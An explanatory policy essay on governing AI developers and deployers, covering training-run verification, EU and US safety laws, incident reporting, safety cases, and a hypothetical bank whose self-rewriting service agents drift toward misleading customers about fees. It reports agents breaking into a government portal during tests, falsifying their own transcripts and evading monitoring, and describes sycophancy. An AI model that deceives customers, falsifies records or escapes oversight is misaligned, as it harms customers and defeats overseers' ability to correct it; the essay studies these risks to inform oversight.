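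Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed a way to detect forbidden training runs. Chips would occasionally store a snapshot of the parameters they were working on, and developers would keep records of their training runs. Inspectors would check that the snapshots from a random sample of chips matched the records. If a forbidden run used 1% of all registered chips, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those chips. Developers could also give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each record when it was made, so that inspectors could later detect any alteration without having held the model itself.

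The weak point is that inspectors can sample only registered chips, so the smuggling that undermines export controls would undermine this too. Countries would have to agree on a count of chips from the factory onwards, and existing chips may lack the security features needed to make the snapshots trustworthy.

A waiting period like the one Amodei proposes, before a developer uses a new model to build its successors, is even harder to verify. It would forbid employees from asking the model for help with that work, which monitoring electricity use would not reveal. Evaluators inside the company would need records of who used the model and for what, and they would have to judge whether each use was allowed. Teaching a model to find mistakes in its own code, for example, makes it both safer and more capable. If safety work is exempt, developers will describe a good deal of their other research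 as safety work.

A limit also has to cover the developers just behind the leaders. If closed developers paused for six months and open ones kept their pace, open models would catch up after about four months and be two months ahead by the end. Catching up would probably take longer in practice, because followers learn a lot by copying leaders and would have nothing new to copy. But a pause among the leaders alone would still shift the frontier towards open models, which no regulator can recall, and a longer pause would shift it further.

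## What follows for developers and deployers

Most of the rules that bind AI companies at the end of 2026 require large developers to document how they handle dangerous abilities, follow those procedures, and report serious accidents. They don't limit speed or copying. Deployers have fewer duties, and the main one, human oversight of high-risk systems, is among those the EU has postponed.

### The duties now in law

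The EU's AI Act generally requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, inform the companies that build on them, respect copyright and summarise their training data. If a model poses systemic risk, the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply.

US states have legislated first. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and reserves most duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds and much of the same wording. Illinois followed in July 2026 and added outside audits, a change that Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026)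 describes as a move from self-reporting to independent verification.

| Duty | Where it applies | Status in December 2026 | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for systemic risks and reduce them | EU | In force | Tests reveal the main dangers |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | California, New York, Illinois | In force in California; New York from January 2027 | Developers have real choices, even under competition |
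| Report critical incidents | California within 15 days; New York and Illinois within 72 hours | In force in California; the others from January 2027 | Somebody notices in time to act |
| Pay for a yearly outside audit | Illinois | From January 2028 | Companies' own reports are not enough |
| Have trained people oversee high-risk systems | Deployers in the EU | Postponed to December 2027 | People can spot an AI system's mistakes |

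These duties mostly require corrective control, not that the developer designed every feature of its model, so Lee's argument that nobody designs software does not undermine them. Competition is a bigger problem for the duties in the second row. New York can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but the developer writes the framework and can weaken it, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says Illinois's auditors will assess compliance, so a developer with an undemanding framework might pass easily.

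Congress could still replace the state laws. Broadband Breakfast (2026) reports in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* that attempts to override them have so far not included a statute. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would leave states free to write rules for deployers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that one of its sponsors is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and to require audits when AI systems help build new AI systems. OpenAI also wants mandatory national requirements, and Lehane (2026) promises in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company will support state bills until Congress acts.

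### What the incident rules leave out

The American reporting duties probably would not have covered the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal. In New York and California, a "critical safety incident" requires death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. An agent that copies a government's internal files without hurting anyone does not clearly meet any of these tests.

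New York's 72-hour reporting deadline also starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. If the law had applied, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare break-in about four weeks sooner, but the deadline would not have made the company notice it earlier. The report would have gone to a state office, which does not have to tell the victim.

Harms that build up through selection fit these definitions even less well. If an AI system persuades ten million people to overpay by $200 each, the total is $2 billion, but a court would be unlikely to call that a single incident. New York's chatbot law of October 2026, which takes effect in June 2027, comes closer to covering such harms. It restricts sycophantic and emotionally manipulative responses to minors, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The law therefore targets a trait that users may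 reward, regardless of what made the trait common.

Both break-ins of summer 2026 happened during internal tests, so it matters whether developers' duties cover models that are not on sale. California and New York require large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is meant to satisfy both California's SB 53 and the EU's rules, covers internal models only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model gets around oversight.

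### Practices for developers

If selection shapes AI models, a developer should write down what it selects for. Before testing a candidate update, it can list the measurements that will decide the release and say which ones can block the release on their own. For example, it might decide that a rise of more than one percentage point in flattery blocks the release, however much user ratings improve. Managers could still break that rule, but they would have to do so knowingly. OpenAI had no such rule when it released its flattering update to GPT-4o.

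The developer can also check whether users reward harmful traits before it trains on their ratings. Suppose users rate 10,000 answers, of which 500 contain unearned praise, and they like 80% of the flattering answers and 70% of the others. If the developer trains only on the 7,050 answers they liked, 400 of those will be flattering, so the share of flattering answers rises from 5% to 5.7%. This increase reflects the covariance in the Price equation, which the developer can calculate from the ratings alone. It could then drop the flattering answers from the training data or give them a lower score.

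A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. In September 2026 OpenAI backed writing safety cases before training runs as well as before release. For a hacking test, the main claim might be that the agents cannot harm outsiders. It would rest on narrower claims, such as that the agents have no route to the internet, that an alarm would sound within an hour if they found one, and that whoever heard the alarm could stop the test. Anyone who had to produce evidence for the claim about the alarm before OpenAI's July tests would have discovered that the company was not using its monitoring software.

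A safety case can also be a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review, by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. An AI company under pressure to start a training run also has a reason to assume the run is safe, so somebody who gains nothing from the run should try to refute the safety case.

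Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, can watch it make decisions about updates. An auditor who comes once a year will see most updates only after their release. Companies were slow to accept this kind of oversight. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that three early policies only expressed an intention to explore oversight by third parties or boards. The value of Anthropic's and OpenAI's later promises to admit evaluators depends on the terms. If the company can remove information from the report, as OpenAI could with METR's, or choose which staff the evaluators meet, the public learns mostly what the company is willing to tell it.

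### Rana and Singh's assessment

These practices concern the model, but an agent can also change after its developer has released it. Existing assessments mostly ask what a model can do and what people intend to use it for. Rana and Singh would add the question "Can this system become a lineage?" They look for five properties in the whole system around the model:

1. Replication: the system can start new copies of itself.
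2. Inheritance: prompts, memories, tools, code or small sets of added parameters persist and pass to later copies.
3. Variation: the system changes through rewriting, fine-tuning, merging or making new tools.
4. Selection: something favours some versions over others, such as rewards, sales, user engagement or success at evading controls.
5. Access: the system can reach the outside world, for instance through a browser, cloud services or an organisation's procedures.

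They cite Continual Harness, a 2026 research system, as a sign of urgency. Its agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during a task, and researchers can update the underlying model without restarting the task.

Rana and Singh want high-impact systems to meet conditions before release. Besides the limits on cloud accounts, self-deployment and unsigned variants described earlier, they want agents to run in a sealed-off environment, with independent logs of risky actions and tests of whether an agent still accepts shutdown in situations unlike those in its training.

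This proposal appears in a short letter that gives no data and doesn't specify how many of the properties a system may have before the conditions apply. Selection is present in almost any product that people pay for, so it can't be the trigger by itself. The list of properties is more useful for finding one to remove. For example, if nothing an agent learns passes to the next agent, sales pressure can only favour versions that already exist.

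### A bank's customer service agents

A bank might run 200 customer service agents on a developer's model. Each agent remembers its conversations and rewrites its own prompt every week. Once a month the bank replaces all 200, making copies of each agent's prompt and memories in proportion to its sales.

| Property | Does it hold? | What the bank can change | What only the developer can change |
|---|---|---|---|
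| Replication | Partly, because the bank's software makes the copies | Who approves new copies | Whether the model tries to copy itself by other means |
| Inheritance | Yes, through prompts and memories | How long memories last and which prompt new copies get | What a new version of the model inherits from the old one |
| Variation | Yes, through weekly rewriting | Whether agents may edit their prompts unsupervised | The model's own parameters |
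| Selection | Yes, through sales | What counts as success | What the model's training rewarded |
| Access | Partly, to accounts and customer messages | Which permissions agents have | How good the model is at getting around them |

The three properties that hold fully are Lewontin's three conditions. Suppose ten of the agents happen to write prompts that play down fees, and these agents sell 1.4 times as much as the rest. The ratio of misleading agents to honest ones starts at 10 to 190 and grows by 40% a month. After nine months, more than half of the agents mislead customers, although nobody at the bank asked for this and the developer's model has not changed.

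The simplest fix is to count only the sales that customers haven't cancelled within three months. If honest agents make 100 sales each and misleading ones make 140, but customers cancel 5% of the honest sales and a third of the misleading ones, each honest agent is credited with 95 sales and each misleading one with about 93. That stops misleading agents from spreading, but hardly makes them rarer. It also favours agents whose customers never notice the fees. The bank therefore still has to check what its agents tell people and delete the prompts that mislead.

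To delete unwanted instructions from its agents' prompts, the bank needs a lineage record that links each prompt to the version it was rewritten from. If a customer complains in the ninth month, staff can trace the sentence about fees to the rewrite that introduced it, then find every agent that inherited it. Without the record, they could only search for the same wording, which later rewrites may have changed. The record would fit on any laptop, since two hundred agents rewriting their prompts weekly produce about 10,400 versions a year, at a page each.

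Memories are harder to keep because they contain customers' personal details, which the bank can't hold longer than it needs under privacy law. The bank could log which memories each agent inherited and delete the contents on schedule, though a later investigation would then be less complete. Software that the agents can't alter should write the log, because OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own transcripts.

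The developer has to contribute to the record too. If it replaces the model behind the agents, prompts that were harmless with the old model may cause harm with the new one. The bank needs notice of the change and time to test the prompts with the new model. Only the developer can tell whether agents at other banks have drifted in the same direction.

Very little AI law requires the bank to do any of this. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, buying an AI product does not by itself make a company a developer under New York's law. In the EU, an agent that sells savings accounts is not normally high-risk, though one that assesses customers for loans is. The strongest legal pressure on the bank comes from older rules against misleading customers, which apply however its agents came to mislead them.

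### Whether people catch the mistakes

The bank might leave its agents as they are and have staff review the agents' conversations. The AI Act also relies on human oversight for high-risk systems. Deployers must assign it to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and providers must design the systems so that those people can stay aware that they may trust the machine too much.

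Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people generally can't do what the policies ask of them. They follow an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice. Green thinks such oversight does harm in some cases, because it makes a faulty system look respectable and shifts the blame for its errors to the person overseeing it. He would require agencies to show that their form of oversight works before relying on it.

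Later experiments mostly support him. In a 2025 study, Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre had 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair.

Training may not solve the problem. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Doctors who received correct AI advice on six cases scored 85%, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six scored 73%. The study was small and had no group without AI, so we can't tell how the doctors would have done by themselves.

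Overseers may also lose the skill they need. A 2025 study of four Polish clinics looked at colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. The share in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28% to 22% after the clinics introduced AI for some examinations. The study compared two periods without assigning doctors at random, so other changes may have contributed.

Some of the evidence is encouraging. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, software scored each breast scan for risk, and two radiologists read the riskiest scans while one read the rest. This procedure found 29% more cancers than ordinary screening, with 44% less reading. Results published in 2026 showed no increase in cancers that surfaced between screenings. The trial tested the whole procedure, not whether radiologists noticed the software's errors. It is still close to what Green recommends, because it directed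 human attention to where it was most likely to matter and measured the result.

Users who approve fewer actions are not always paying less attention. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of its programming agent let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often. These figures don't show whether the interruptions came at the right moments.

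The bank can measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes by planting some. Airports do this with baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If the bank adds 50 misleading conversations to a month's reviews and staff flag 35, they are catching about 70%. The planted conversations have to resemble the real ones, or the figure will be too high.

The bank can use that number to decide how many conversations to review. If its agents hold 60,000 a day, reading them all at three minutes each would take about 375 people, while reading 600 would take four. If one conversation in 1,000 is misleading and reviewers catch 70% of the misleading ones they read, reading 600 a day gives them about an 88% chance of finding at least one in a five-day week. That is enough to detect a trait that spreads over months, but far too little to protect each customer. For an irreversible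 action, such as transferring someone's savings, the bank needs a check before the agent acts.

### When both sides profited

In the bank example, neither company chose to mislead anyone, but both made money from it, the bank through fees and the developer by charging for every conversation. Something similar happened without AI at Wells Fargo, which American authorities fined $185 million in 2016 after its employees had opened up to two million accounts that customers may not have authorised. Wells Fargo's rules forbade this, but it set aggressive sales targets and rewarded employees for meeting them. It had dismissed about 5,300 employees, which removed offenders much as deleting an agent would. It then scrapped the sales targets for its branches, which changed the behaviour it selected for.

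Customers should be able to claim from the bank, because it is the company they dealt with and it decided what to reward. The bank and the developer can then argue about how to divide the cost. The new American laws do little to settle that argument. For instance, New York's law expressly leaves a large developer free to claim that another person, entity "or factor" was responsible for a catastrophe or critical incident, and it gives victims no new right to sue.

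An experiment could help. Take the bank's original prompts and the ones that emerged after nine months, run both on the developer's model and on a rival's, and count how often the answers mislead customers about fees. The results might look like this:

| | Developer's model | Rival's model |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 1% | 1% |
| Prompts after nine months | 9% | 3% |

With these invented figures, neither the bank nor the developer can put all the blame on the other. The model rarely misled anyone until the bank's process changed the prompts, but the new prompts do much less harm on a rival's model. They add eight percentage points on the developer's model and two on the rival's, so six of the eight depend on combining these prompts with this model. No formula can divide those six points fairly, because removing either cause would remove all six.

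It would be better to divide the cost according to what each company knew or could cheaply have found out, and what it could have changed. The bank could have read a sample of conversations before copying its best sellers, and it should bear most of the cost if it didn't. The developer could have tested how its model behaves when a prompt rewards sales, and warned its customers. The developer's share should rise with how much it already knew. If thirty other banks had reported the same drift and it had kept selling the model without a warning, it would be hard to argue that the developer should keep the profit.
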